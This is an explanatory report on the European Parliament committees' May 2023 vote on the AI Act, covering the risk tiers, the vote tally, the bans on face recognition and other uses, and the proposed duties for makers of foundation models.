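# The European Parliament committee vote on the AI Act, 11 May 2023

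## What the committees voted on and how the members voted

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the Union adopted it in 2024. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament voted jointly on a long list of changes to the Commission's text. The vote set a draft of the Parliament's position for talks with the governments of the member states. The Parliament's press release of that day, *AI Act*, called it a "draft negotiating mandate". The full Parliament still had to endorse it in June.

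A ban on live face recognition in public places and duties for the makers of foundation models drew most of the attention. Foundation models are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that can be used for many different tasks. Both changes were part of a much bigger package that the political groups had negotiated as a whole.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Commission designed the Act so that the rules for an AI system would depend mainly on its use. The Act forbids some uses, such as social scoring, which is the grading of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. High-risk systems, the second tier, are legal, but the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must first meet requirements on areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. This tier includes safety parts of products that already need official checks,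 such as medical devices, and systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Systems in a third tier have only transparency requirements. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine. Most other software has no new obligations.

Much of the bargaining was over which risk tier products would fall into, because a company has to take on a compliance programme if its product is moved into the high-risk tier and can no longer sell it in the EU if it is moved into the top tier.

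### Why two committees and two rapporteurs

EU laws of this kind begin with a Commission proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have to agree on one text. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the AI Act, describes the two as "on equal footing". Each first settles its own position, and then negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors in talks called trilogues.

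In the European Parliament, a committee member called the rapporteur writes a draft report on a proposed law, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate over it. The AI Act involved two committees because the Commission had based it on two articles of the EU treaties. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) handles matters under Article 114, the power to harmonise rules for the internal market. The Commission also invoked Article 16, on the protection of personal data, for the rules on police use of live biometric identification, and data protection is the responsibility of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).

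The Parliament named the IMCO and LIBE committees in June 2021 but did not settle how they would share the work until December. The co-rapporteurs were appointed on 1 December 2021, according to the procedural record in the final committee report (European Parliament, 2023). Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, represented IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, represented LIBE. The two committees would meet jointly and vote once on a single text. Three more committees (industry, culture and legal affairs) became associated committees, and two others gave opinions. Including the twelve shadow rapporteurs, fourteen members had a negotiating role.

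### From the proposal to the deal of April 2023

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. On 20 April 2022, the co-rapporteurs published their draft report, European Parliament (2022), with 309 amendments. They said it contained only the points on which they "could easily agree". They accepted the proposal's risk tiers, added predictive policing (software that estimates who is likely to offend) to the prohibited uses, and proposed new high-risk uses, including triaging patients and influencing votes. Their committees first debated the draft on 11 May 2022. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* that Tudorache argued a narrow definition of AI would leave gaps in oversight. The two negotiators of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest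 in the Parliament, urged caution. Axel Voss did not want to hinder the development of AI, and Deirdre Clune passed on complaints from industry and academics that some definitions were hard to interpret.

The other members then proposed amendments. Agence Europe put the number before the committees on 30 June 2022 at some 3,000, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, later spoke of 3,300. Voting on each one separately would not have produced a coherent law, so the negotiators merged the proposals into compromise amendments, each of which rewrites a block of the bill and replaces the individual amendments to it. In the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), the package of 9 May 2023, the first block covers the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and the second covers technical standards, conformity checks and registration.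 Little of this work happened in open session. The joint meeting that considered the compromise amendments lasted 46 minutes, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022). Kim Van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, said the negotiations took hundreds of hours over a year and a half.

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 December the Council unanimously adopted its position, a date recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The governments were now ready to negotiate, but the Parliament was not. It also had a new subject to consider, because the Commission's proposal contained no rules written for models like the one behind ChatGPT. Tudorache later told the plenary that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by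 storm".

The committee vote was postponed several times. In the spring it was still planned for 26 April, Thomas Mangin reported in *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. The political groups reached their deal a day after that date, on 27 April 2023. In his Agence Europe article on the deal, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, Mangin wrote that some members had wanted a separate law for general-purpose AI.

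A Parliament official told the news site Euractiv that the deal required all groups to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* names one partial exception, the EPP, which kept the right to contest part of the ban on biometric identification and got a separate vote on that subject on 11 May. The co-rapporteurs tabled the report on 22 May. The think tank Open Future counted 771 amendments in it. The plenary endorsed the report on 14 June, and the trilogues opened the same evening.

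### The rest of the package

The Commission had defined AI by a list of programming techniques and by its pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The committees dropped both elements. According to CYBERSEC Forum's *European Parliament's Leading Committees give green-light to the AI Act* (2023), their definition covers machine-based systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The word "implicit" matters for systems that learn their objectives from data. The definition follows the OECD's wording and was among the less contentious parts of the file. Several political groups and trade associations had asked for the alignment, and Tudorache said that every group agreed to it.

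Two additions to the high-risk list concerned politics and the media. One covered AI systems meant to influence voters in political campaigns. The 2022 draft had already included this category in another form. The other covered recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, on social media platforms with more than 45 million users. Centre-left members obtained the second addition in the last weeks of the talks. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *AI Act* (2023) that it would raise compliance costs for successful companies and harm innovation.

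Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their own work, would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, examining the system's likely effect on people's rights where they use it. The duty fell on deployers because a provider can test a product in general but cannot know how a particular housing office or employer will use it. Public authorities would also have to publish the result. Benifei had announced the idea at the first debate in May 2022, and the groups agreed on 29 March 2023 that the requirement should apply to all users of high-risk systems.

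The Commission had proposed a European board for supervision, and the 2022 draft gave that board more tasks. The May 2023 text replaced it with an AI Office. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament summary of the report, describes the Office as an independent body based in Brussels. The Office would advise national authorities, promote a common interpretation of the rules, and hold regular talks with developers of foundation models. Tudorache presented the new structure as a way to avoid repeating mistakes made with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

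The committees also gave people the right to complain about AI systems and to receive an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects their rights. They exempted research and many open-source components. They also promoted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it.

### The "significant risk" filter

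One change, however, would reduce obligations. Under the Commission's proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The committees added the condition that the system must also pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Whether a risk is significant would depend on its combined severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on whether it could affect an individual, a number of people or a particular group. At the Greens' request, severe environmental risk would also count for systems that run infrastructure such as energy grids.

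The filter is meant to distinguish between, for example, a hiring program that ranks applicants, which can affect whether someone gets a job, and one that converts their CVs into a common file format, which almost certainly can't. Without the filter, both could fall under "recruitment" in the annex and face the same paperwork. CCIA Europe counted the higher threshold among the "useful improvements", though it otherwise accused the committees of abandoning the risk-based approach. It argued that the law should regulate specific systems that pose a clear risk rather than treat broad categories as dangerous in themselves.

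Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed most of the package but wanted the filter removed. *Big wins, but gaps remain* describes it as a "self-assessment based carve out" that threatened to turn the Act into self-regulation. The worry is that the provider judges first, saves money if it finds its system harmless, and applies criteria that are all matters of degree. Under the committees' text, a provider who thought a listed system harmless had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. A provider who misclassified a system and sold it before that deadline risked a fine. These checks made the filter more than self-assessment, but it would still have depended on authorities having enough staff to read the notifications, since silence counted as consent.

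The filter survived into the final law in a different form. The governments had wanted something similar, and their position of December 2022 already spared systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024 treats a listed system as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk, and it ties that exception to four situations:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
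- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Access Now's objection had mixed results. The criteria became much tighter, but the three-month review disappeared. Under the 2024 text, the provider documents its own assessment, registers the system in an EU database and shows the documentation to authorities on request.

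### The vote

The Parliament's press release gives the result as 84 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions, and most of the coverage repeated those figures. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only 83 names in favour. The roll call is the better source, because the tabled report also gives 83 and its attendance list for the final vote contains 102 names, the same number as the roll call. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report published the day after the vote, already gave 83. Neither of the Parliament's figures comes with an explanation, but the press office probably used a provisional count from the room. Attendance seems to have shifted during the session, since the totals for the separate biometric vote in Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* add up to 104.

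| Political group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 2 | 0 | 0 |
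| **Total** | **83** | **7** | **12** |

The text would have passed by 57 to 33 even if all 26 EPP members who supported it had voted against. But the co-rapporteurs wanted a large majority going into the plenary and then the talks with the governments, and the EPP had agreed not to let the biometric dispute threaten its support for the whole file. On the day of the vote, Voss still complained of a "fear-driven approach to AI" in a statement that IEU Monitoring (2023) republished.

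Members further to the right voted in no clear pattern. The four French members of Identity and Democracy voted in favour, while the group's Italian members, a German and a Dane abstained. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, told the plenary in June that he usually opposes EU legislation but supported this proposal because it protected people's rights.

That June debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), is also the best evidence of what the dissenters thought, though they spoke a month after the committee vote. The Left's two negotiators on the file, Kateřina Konečná and Cornelia Ernst, had both voted against the text that all groups were supposed to back. Konečná objected mainly to the filter, which meant that the text no longer automatically classed AI as high-risk when it was used to decide on access to education, assess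 job applicants or dismiss staff. She could think of no case in which such uses would not be high-risk. She also objected that employers could monitor staff with AI without their consent. Ernst wanted a complete ban on face recognition, including on recordings, and refused to support any regulation that would help to "perfect" human rights violations at the Union's external borders.

The critics in the centre and on the right had nearly opposite reasons. Arba Kokalari, one of two Swedish EPP members who voted against, wanted the police to have live AI tools to stop terrorist attacks and child kidnappings. Dita Charanzová of Renew, who abstained, compared AI to a hammer, which people don't ban just because they hit their fingers with it. Anders Vistisen of Identity and Democracy, who also abstained, was open to regulation but feared that pressure on technology companies would lead them to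 censor their users.

Andreas Schwab was the only EPP member to abstain, yet in June he called the compromise exceptionally good and was pleased that it spared medical technology from double regulation. He also defended his group's request for separate votes on missing children and terrorism, which may be why he abstained, though he did not say so.

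## The bans on face recognition in public and other uses of AI

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids. The most disputed is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, such as the way they walk. In a live system, cameras film passers-by and software converts each face into a set of numbers, which it compares with those of the faces on a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, an officer gets an alert. Police can also run the same comparison on recordings, hours or years after the event.

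### Four versions of Article 5

The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited live identification by the police in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The suspected crime had to be listed in the EU's law on arrest warrants and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency the approval could come afterwards. In their December 2022 position, the governments kept this structure but widened the exceptions, for example to cover threats against critical infrastructure.

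The Parliament removed all three exceptions. It also extended the ban beyond the police, so that a shop or a football club could not scan its visitors either. In their preambles, the Commission and the Council both describe restrictions on live identification "for the purpose of law enforcement", but the Parliament deleted that passage, as the side-by-side comparison in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows.

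The Commission and the governments did not propose banning the use of face recognition on recordings. They classed it as high-risk, so the police could use a system that met the requirements for high-risk systems. The Parliament allowed it only if a court had authorised the search and the search concerned a specific serious crime that had already happened.

| Use of AI | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
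|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for police, three exceptions | Ban for police, wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, except for serious crime with court approval | High-risk, with approval for most police searches |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Duty to inform people | Duty to inform people | Ban | Ban, for a shorter list of traits |
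| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border control | Same as Commission | Ban in four settings | Ban at work and in education |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | No rule | No rule | Ban | Ban |

### The other new bans

Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their physical features, often without identifying them. For example, a program might guess a person's religion or sexual orientation from a photograph. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation among the traits that the Parliament's ban covered. The final law dropped gender and citizenship from the list.

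The co-rapporteurs' 2022 draft included a ban on predictive policing, but only for criminal offences. The April 2023 deal extended the ban to administrative offences. Euractiv traced this change to the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud because of a flawed algorithm. Tax officials ran that system, so a ban limited to crime prediction could have missed it. The ban in the final law again covers only criminal offences, and only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It would therefore probably not cover a system like the Dutch one, although other parts of the Act could apply.

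The ban on emotion recognition covered law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. People in these settings usually can't refuse to take part, and they could lose a job or a place at a school because of a wrong reading. Some members also doubted that the technology worked. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, mocked systems that are supposed to detect whether Manfred Weber, the leader of the EPP, is happy or cross. The governments accepted the ban for workplaces and education, and the final text exempts medical and safety uses there. Police and border guards may still use emotion recognition, which the text classes as high-risk.

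The ban on untargeted scraping was aimed at companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that copied photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces the ability to search them. The ban went into the final law almost unchanged, probably in part because it left the police free to keep and search their own databases.

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, also wanted to ban software that looks for "abnormal" behaviour in public. France had just passed a law allowing cameras at the 2024 Olympics to flag abandoned packages and dangerous crowding. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) reports that supporters said the system would not scan faces, though it would detect gait and gestures. The plenary rejected the extra ban in June by 306 to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Breyer's *Historic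 vote* (2023).

Human rights organisations saw migration as the main gap in the bans. Access Now wanted to ban automated risk assessments of migrants and to stop authorities from using software that forecasts people's movements to prevent them from arriving. The committees instead classed several such systems as high-risk. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint on the day of the vote in *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023). After the plenary, Access Now's Caterina Rodelli said that the Parliament had drawn "a thick line between the haves and the have nots" (Bracy, *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*). The final law gave migrants less protection than the committees had proposed, because the ban on emotion recognition no longer covers borders.

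### The case for exceptions and the case for a full ban

The EPP's best argument was that police sometimes have only hours to act. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the group, told the plenary that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. The Parliament's exception for recordings would have been little help in such a case. It required a court's approval and a serious crime that had already taken place, so the police could not have used it to find a child who had wandered off or a known terrorist on the way to an attack.

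Supporters of exceptions also trusted European courts to limit the use of face recognition. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, regretted that opponents mentioned China whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern, because the debate was about states under the rule of law. His colleague Andreas Schwab asked for respect for countries where terrorism had played a large role. Their position resembles the usual argument for wiretaps, which are also intrusive but which most democracies allow with a judge's approval.

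One weakness of the comparison is that a wiretap targets a suspect's line, while a live camera has to check the face of everyone who walks past to find one person. Supporters of a full ban therefore regarded even a narrow search as mass surveillance. Amnesty International argued that no technical or legal fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban in a joint opinion in June 2021.

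Breyer also argued that the exceptions would nearly always give the police a legal reason to keep the cameras running, because courts are looking for thousands of people at any time. He warned that people under constant observation would stop protesting and start to conform. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member, asked members to imagine the worst politician in their country in control of such a system.

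The two camps agreed on more than this debate suggests. Schwab said his group wanted total surveillance to remain illegal, and Tudorache accepted the police needed some access to the technology after a serious crime. They disagreed on whether legal safeguards would hold once the cameras were in place, and on how much the cameras would help the police.

### Whether safeguards hold

Rob Rooken, the Dutch conservative who supported the bill, predicted that governments would first use face recognition to find terrorists and missing children, then extend it to serious crime and later to other suspects. Lagodinsky pointed to Russia, where the police had used it to identify people in the street and the metro and arrest them for political reasons. He noted that Russia, too, had acted under its criminal laws.

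Britain is a better comparison for the EU because it is a democracy whose police have used live face recognition for years. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force changed its policy and later resumed using it. London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials between 2016 and 2019, and by 2025 it was deploying the system about 200 times a year.

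This history partly supports both sides, because a court enforced limits but use still grew far beyond emergencies. Britain had no dedicated law with a closed list of purposes like the one the Commission proposed for the EU, so the British experience can't show whether such a list would have kept use within those purposes.

### How much the police gain

Benifei told the plenary that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety. Breyer said that they had not found a single terrorist and that up to 99% of alerts were false. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, argued that criminals would learn to hide. He cited a Pentagon test in which soldiers got past an AI system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes or dressing as a tree. That system was designed to detect people rather than recognise faces, so the test is weak evidence about watchlists, though a mask or a lowered head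 can defeat face recognition too.

Early results were poor. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied the London trials in 2019 and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. By the spring of 2023 the software was much better. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by the London and South Wales forces with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list and raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at less strict settings false alerts disproportionately affected Black people.

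Even a system this accurate can produce mostly false alerts if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose 60,000 people walk past and one of them is a missing child. The system will raise about ten false alerts and at most one correct one. If the crowd instead includes twenty wanted people, it will find about eighteen of them, with the same ten false alerts. Breyer's figure could therefore be right for some searches even if the software is good. Most alerts will be wrong in the searches that the EPP used to justify its exceptions, those for one child or one terrorist. How much this matters depends on whether an officer compares the two photographs before stopping the person.

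Later figures indicate that live face recognition helps with routine policing, though none of the EU drafts was meant to allow that use. The Metropolitan Police reported more than 900 arrests with the help of the technology in the year to September 2025. It had scanned about three million faces and counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. The force doesn't know how many of the people it arrested would have been found anyway, and ordinary wanted suspects are a different group from the missing children and terrorists in the EPP's argument.

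### The April bargain and the separate vote

In mid-April 2023, some members proposed banning AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications, such as software that scans everyone's messages. The proposal overlapped with another bill before the Civil Liberties committee, which would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material. The EPP opposed the ban, and the other groups dropped it. In exchange, Euractiv reported, the EPP had to accept extending the ban on biometric identification from live use to recordings, with an exception for police investigations of serious crime.

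The committees then voted separately on biometric identification on 11 May. Agence Europe reported 58 votes for the ban, 10 against and 36 abstentions, a more comfortable majority than expected. A European Pirates press release from Breyer's side gave the result as 57:36:10. This probably means 36 votes against and 10 abstentions, since the second number is normally the votes against, as in the release about the June vote on behavioural surveillance. The Pirates' count is more plausible because the EPP opposed the ban and had 29 members in the final vote that day. If Agence Europe's order were correct, most of the group would have abstained on its own main objection. The official roll call covers only the final vote on the report, so it doesn't show which count is right.

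Accounts also differ on what the members voted on. Euractiv had expected the EPP to contest the ban on searching recordings. In June, Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* stated that the committees had rejected an EPP amendment on recordings and that the groups agreed on the court-approved exception only afterwards. That order is wrong, because Euractiv had described the exception in April and Agence Europe had included it in its own report on the committee vote.

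The vote most likely concerned the ban on live identification, point (d) of Article 5(1). Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote* links it to that ban. The EPP's requests for separate votes on missing children and terrorism, which Schwab said dated from the committee stage, also concerned exceptions to the live ban. On the eve of the vote, in Agence Europe's *Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*, Benifei called it "a point that is not part of the compromise". This also fits the live ban, since the limits on recordings were part of the April deal.

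### From the plenary to the law in force

In June, the EPP tried again to restore exceptions close to the Commission's original three, tabling amendments that covered missing people, terrorist attacks and serious crime. According to Volpicelli (2023), the group did so over the objections of its own negotiators on the Act. Benifei accused it of breaking the agreement between the groups.

The plenary rejected the amendments on 14 June. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) gives the vote for the full ban as 335 to 235. The vote on the exception for missing people was closer, with 268 in favour and 300 against. If 17 members had switched sides, the Parliament would have entered the talks with an exception in its text. Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023) described the EPP amendments as having "overwhelmingly failed", which is too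 strong for the missing people exception. Benifei told the press it was better to respect pacts because "otherwise, you lose face".

The majority for a full ban was thus fragile when it came to the most sympathetic exception, and the governments were much less divided. Diplomats from four large member states told Volpicelli that a full ban was out of the question. The December 2023 deal restored all three exceptions, as the European Parliament announced at the time. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes.

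The Parliament obtained tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed. The list of crimes shrank from 32 categories to 16, and the crimes must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Before using a system, the police have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start without it but must apply within 24 hours, and if approval is refused, they have to stop and delete the data. The ban no longer covers private companies, whose use of face recognition falls mainly under data protection law.

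The Parliament conceded more on recordings. Its December announcement still described searches for people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", but Article 26 of the adopted Act requires only "a criminal offence". The police have up to 48 hours to request approval, and they need none when they first try to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. In *EU*, a statement on the December deal, Amnesty International accused the three institutions of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". The accusation overstates what the law permits for live cameras, whose use still requires a specific purpose and approval. It is easier to defend for recordings, because police who film a demonstration can search the footage later under looser rules.

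Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking it have been possible since August of that year. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since added a ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people.

Under the Act, police may use live identification only if their member state has first passed a law setting out which exceptions to the ban they may use and who approves each request. Member states may also adopt stricter rules, including for recordings, so a country can still choose the system that the committees voted for in May 2023.

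## The duties proposed for makers of foundation models

The committees also had to decide what to require of companies such as OpenAI, whose models other firms build into thousands of products. The Commission's 2021 proposal offered little help because it sorted systems by their use, and a large language model has no fixed use. Such a model learns from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can then summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants, depending on what the user types.

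### A model without a fixed use

The proposal would have placed the duties on whichever firm turned the model into a high-risk product. That firm often only rents access to the model over the internet and can't inspect the training data, so it might be unable to meet the requirements on data quality. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that the Act's risk-based approach was too limited for systems like ChatGPT, because developers don't build them for a particular context and they are so easy to use that they spread on an unprecedented scale.

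The governments were discussing the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* points out. Their December 2022 position extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that other firms might build into high-risk products, and left the details to a later Commission decision. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) describes this approach as extremely controversial. Critics found the definition too vague and the legal liabilities too heavy for open-source projects. The definition gave image and speech recognition as examples, so it could have covered fairly simple software as well as ChatGPT.

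### From text generators to foundation models

The Parliament started later, and the co-rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 had no amendments on general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report*. Agence Europe reported at the time that Tudorache had assured makers of general-purpose systems that they would bear no "regulatory burden". The draft did, however, expand the high-risk list to include software that writes news or scientific articles.

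That idea came back in February 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The co-rapporteurs wanted to class systems that generate text without human oversight as high-risk, to limit disinformation campaigns. The European Conservative reported that most of the critics in the Parliament came from the centre-right. One of them, Voss, objected that the change would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT amendment shows the EU is regulating by outrage* (2023) gave as examples Grammarly, which corrects writing, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code.

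The accusation of regulating by outrage was unfair because the idea predated ChatGPT. Tiulkanov's *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* traced it to amendments 3237 and 3238, which the two co-rapporteurs and their colleagues tabled in 2022. The complaint about breadth was harder to answer, and the high-risk list the committees adopted in May did not include text generators.

The co-rapporteurs had already proposed a different approach on 14 March 2023, with separate duties for general-purpose AI, which they defined by how developers train a system and how widely they can adapt it. The political groups then worked on the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a draft of 14 April that leaked to the press. It applied nearly the same definition to "foundational models" and put their makers' duties in a new Article 28b. Tudorache told Reuters that he was "positively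 surprised" at how easily the groups had converged on these rules.

### What Article 28b required

The plenary adopted the committees' Article 28b in June with only small edits, so the European Parliament's official text from that month sets out the duties in full. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can be used for many purposes it was not specifically designed for. Under these definitions, GPT-4 is a foundation model and ChatGPT is a system built on it.

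The duties fell on the provider, which could also be a firm that had commissioned the model from someone else. Providers that gave their models away were covered too, because the definition applied "whether for payment or free of charge", as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out. A company that only used a foundation model had no duties under Article 28b, though it could have others if its own system was high-risk.

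Before release, the provider had to show that it had identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This work had to begin before development and continue throughout it. The provider had to document any remaining risks. It could use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible biases.

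The model also had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and keep them throughout its life. Interpretability means that people can understand why a model gives a particular answer. Nobody in 2023 could fully explain the output of a large language model, so the strictness of this requirement depended on what regulators would accept as "appropriate". In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that doesn't resist when its developers correct it or shut it down. The text does not define corrigibility, and a court might have read it more loosely to mean that developers must be able to fix a model's errors.

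Providers could have independent experts evaluate the model for these qualities, but they did not need an outside certificate because, according to the preamble, methods for third-party audits were still under development and few people had the expertise to carry them out. The preamble instead points to techniques that the industry was developing itself, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

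Providers also had to follow standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, once such standards existed. They had to design models so that the energy and resources they consumed could be measured and logged.

Most of the remaining duties concerned records. The provider would have to write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building products on its model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. It would also need a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for meeting the article's requirements, with some freedom to experiment in setting it up. It would have to register the model in an EU database, with an entry describing the data sources, computing power, training time, test results, and the model's capabilities and limitations. The entry would also have to explain why any remaining risks could not be reduced.

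### What changed between April and May

| Subject | Draft of 14 April | Text of 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | Compulsory for risk work and model evaluation | One suitable method among others |
| Data governance, documentation, quality management, registration | Required | Required, almost the same wording |
| Energy and resources | No duty | Efficiency standards and logging |
| Support for firms that rent access to a model | Binding for as long as the service runs | Mostly in the preamble |
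| Checks on business customers | Required | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Duty to monitor and report | No duty in Article 28b |
| Illegal content | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards that respect free expression |
| Copyrighted training data | Duty to document and disclose its use | Duty to publish a summary |
| Large training runs | AI Office monitors them | AI Office monitors them |

The largest duty dropped from the April draft was the requirement to check business customers. Under that draft, a downstream firm could use a model only after giving the provider its contact details, a copy of an identity document, any entry in a trade register and a promise to follow EU law. The provider then had to check random samples of customers throughout the model's lifetime and compare their intended uses with their actual ones. Banks do something similar to detect money laundering. OpenAI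 could have carried out such checks on firms that paid for access to its servers, but a developer could not have done so while letting anyone download its model.

The provisions on "large training runs" stayed in the text, but they were already weak. Both drafts define a large training run as the production of a powerful AI model with computing resources "above a very high threshold", and neither gives a number. The AI Office was to issue guidelines on the threshold, keep a record of the runs it knew about and publish an annual report on foundation models. Developers did not have to announce a run or ask permission for it.

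### Generative AI, open source and fines

Providers whose models were used in generative AI had three further duties. The text defines generative AI as systems specifically intended to produce content such as complex text, images, audio or video. The duties also applied to companies that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

Makers would have to ensure that people knew they were dealing with an AI system, and to train and design their models with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law. They would also have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Reuters reported that Voss wanted to require companies to get permission from rights holders before using their work, but that the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive. Even the summary could have been hard to write, because copyright in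 Europe arises automatically, without registration, so a company that has copied billions of web pages has no list showing which are protected.

The committees' text proposed the same duties for open-source developers of foundation models as for other developers of these models. Its exemption for open-source components did not cover foundation models, and Article 28b explicitly included those released under free and open-source licences.

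The maximum fine for breaking these rules was €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a banned use of AI, the maximum was €40 million or 7%. The €10 million maximum applied to companies with a turnover below €500 million, although authorities had to take a company's size into account when setting fines.

### Preparing a GPT-like model for release

A company that wanted to sell a model like GPT-4 in the EU, both as a chatbot and as a service for other firms, would have to start complying before training. It would examine its sources (such as web pages, books and computer code) for unsuitable material and bias, and begin a record of the copyrighted works it uses. During training, it would log how much electricity its computers consume.

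The company then tests for risks it can reasonably foresee. The model might explain how to make a poison, attribute an invented crime to a real person, or rate job applicants differently because of their names. The company can use outside experts or another suitable method. If it reduces invented facts but can't eliminate them, it records this and explains why.

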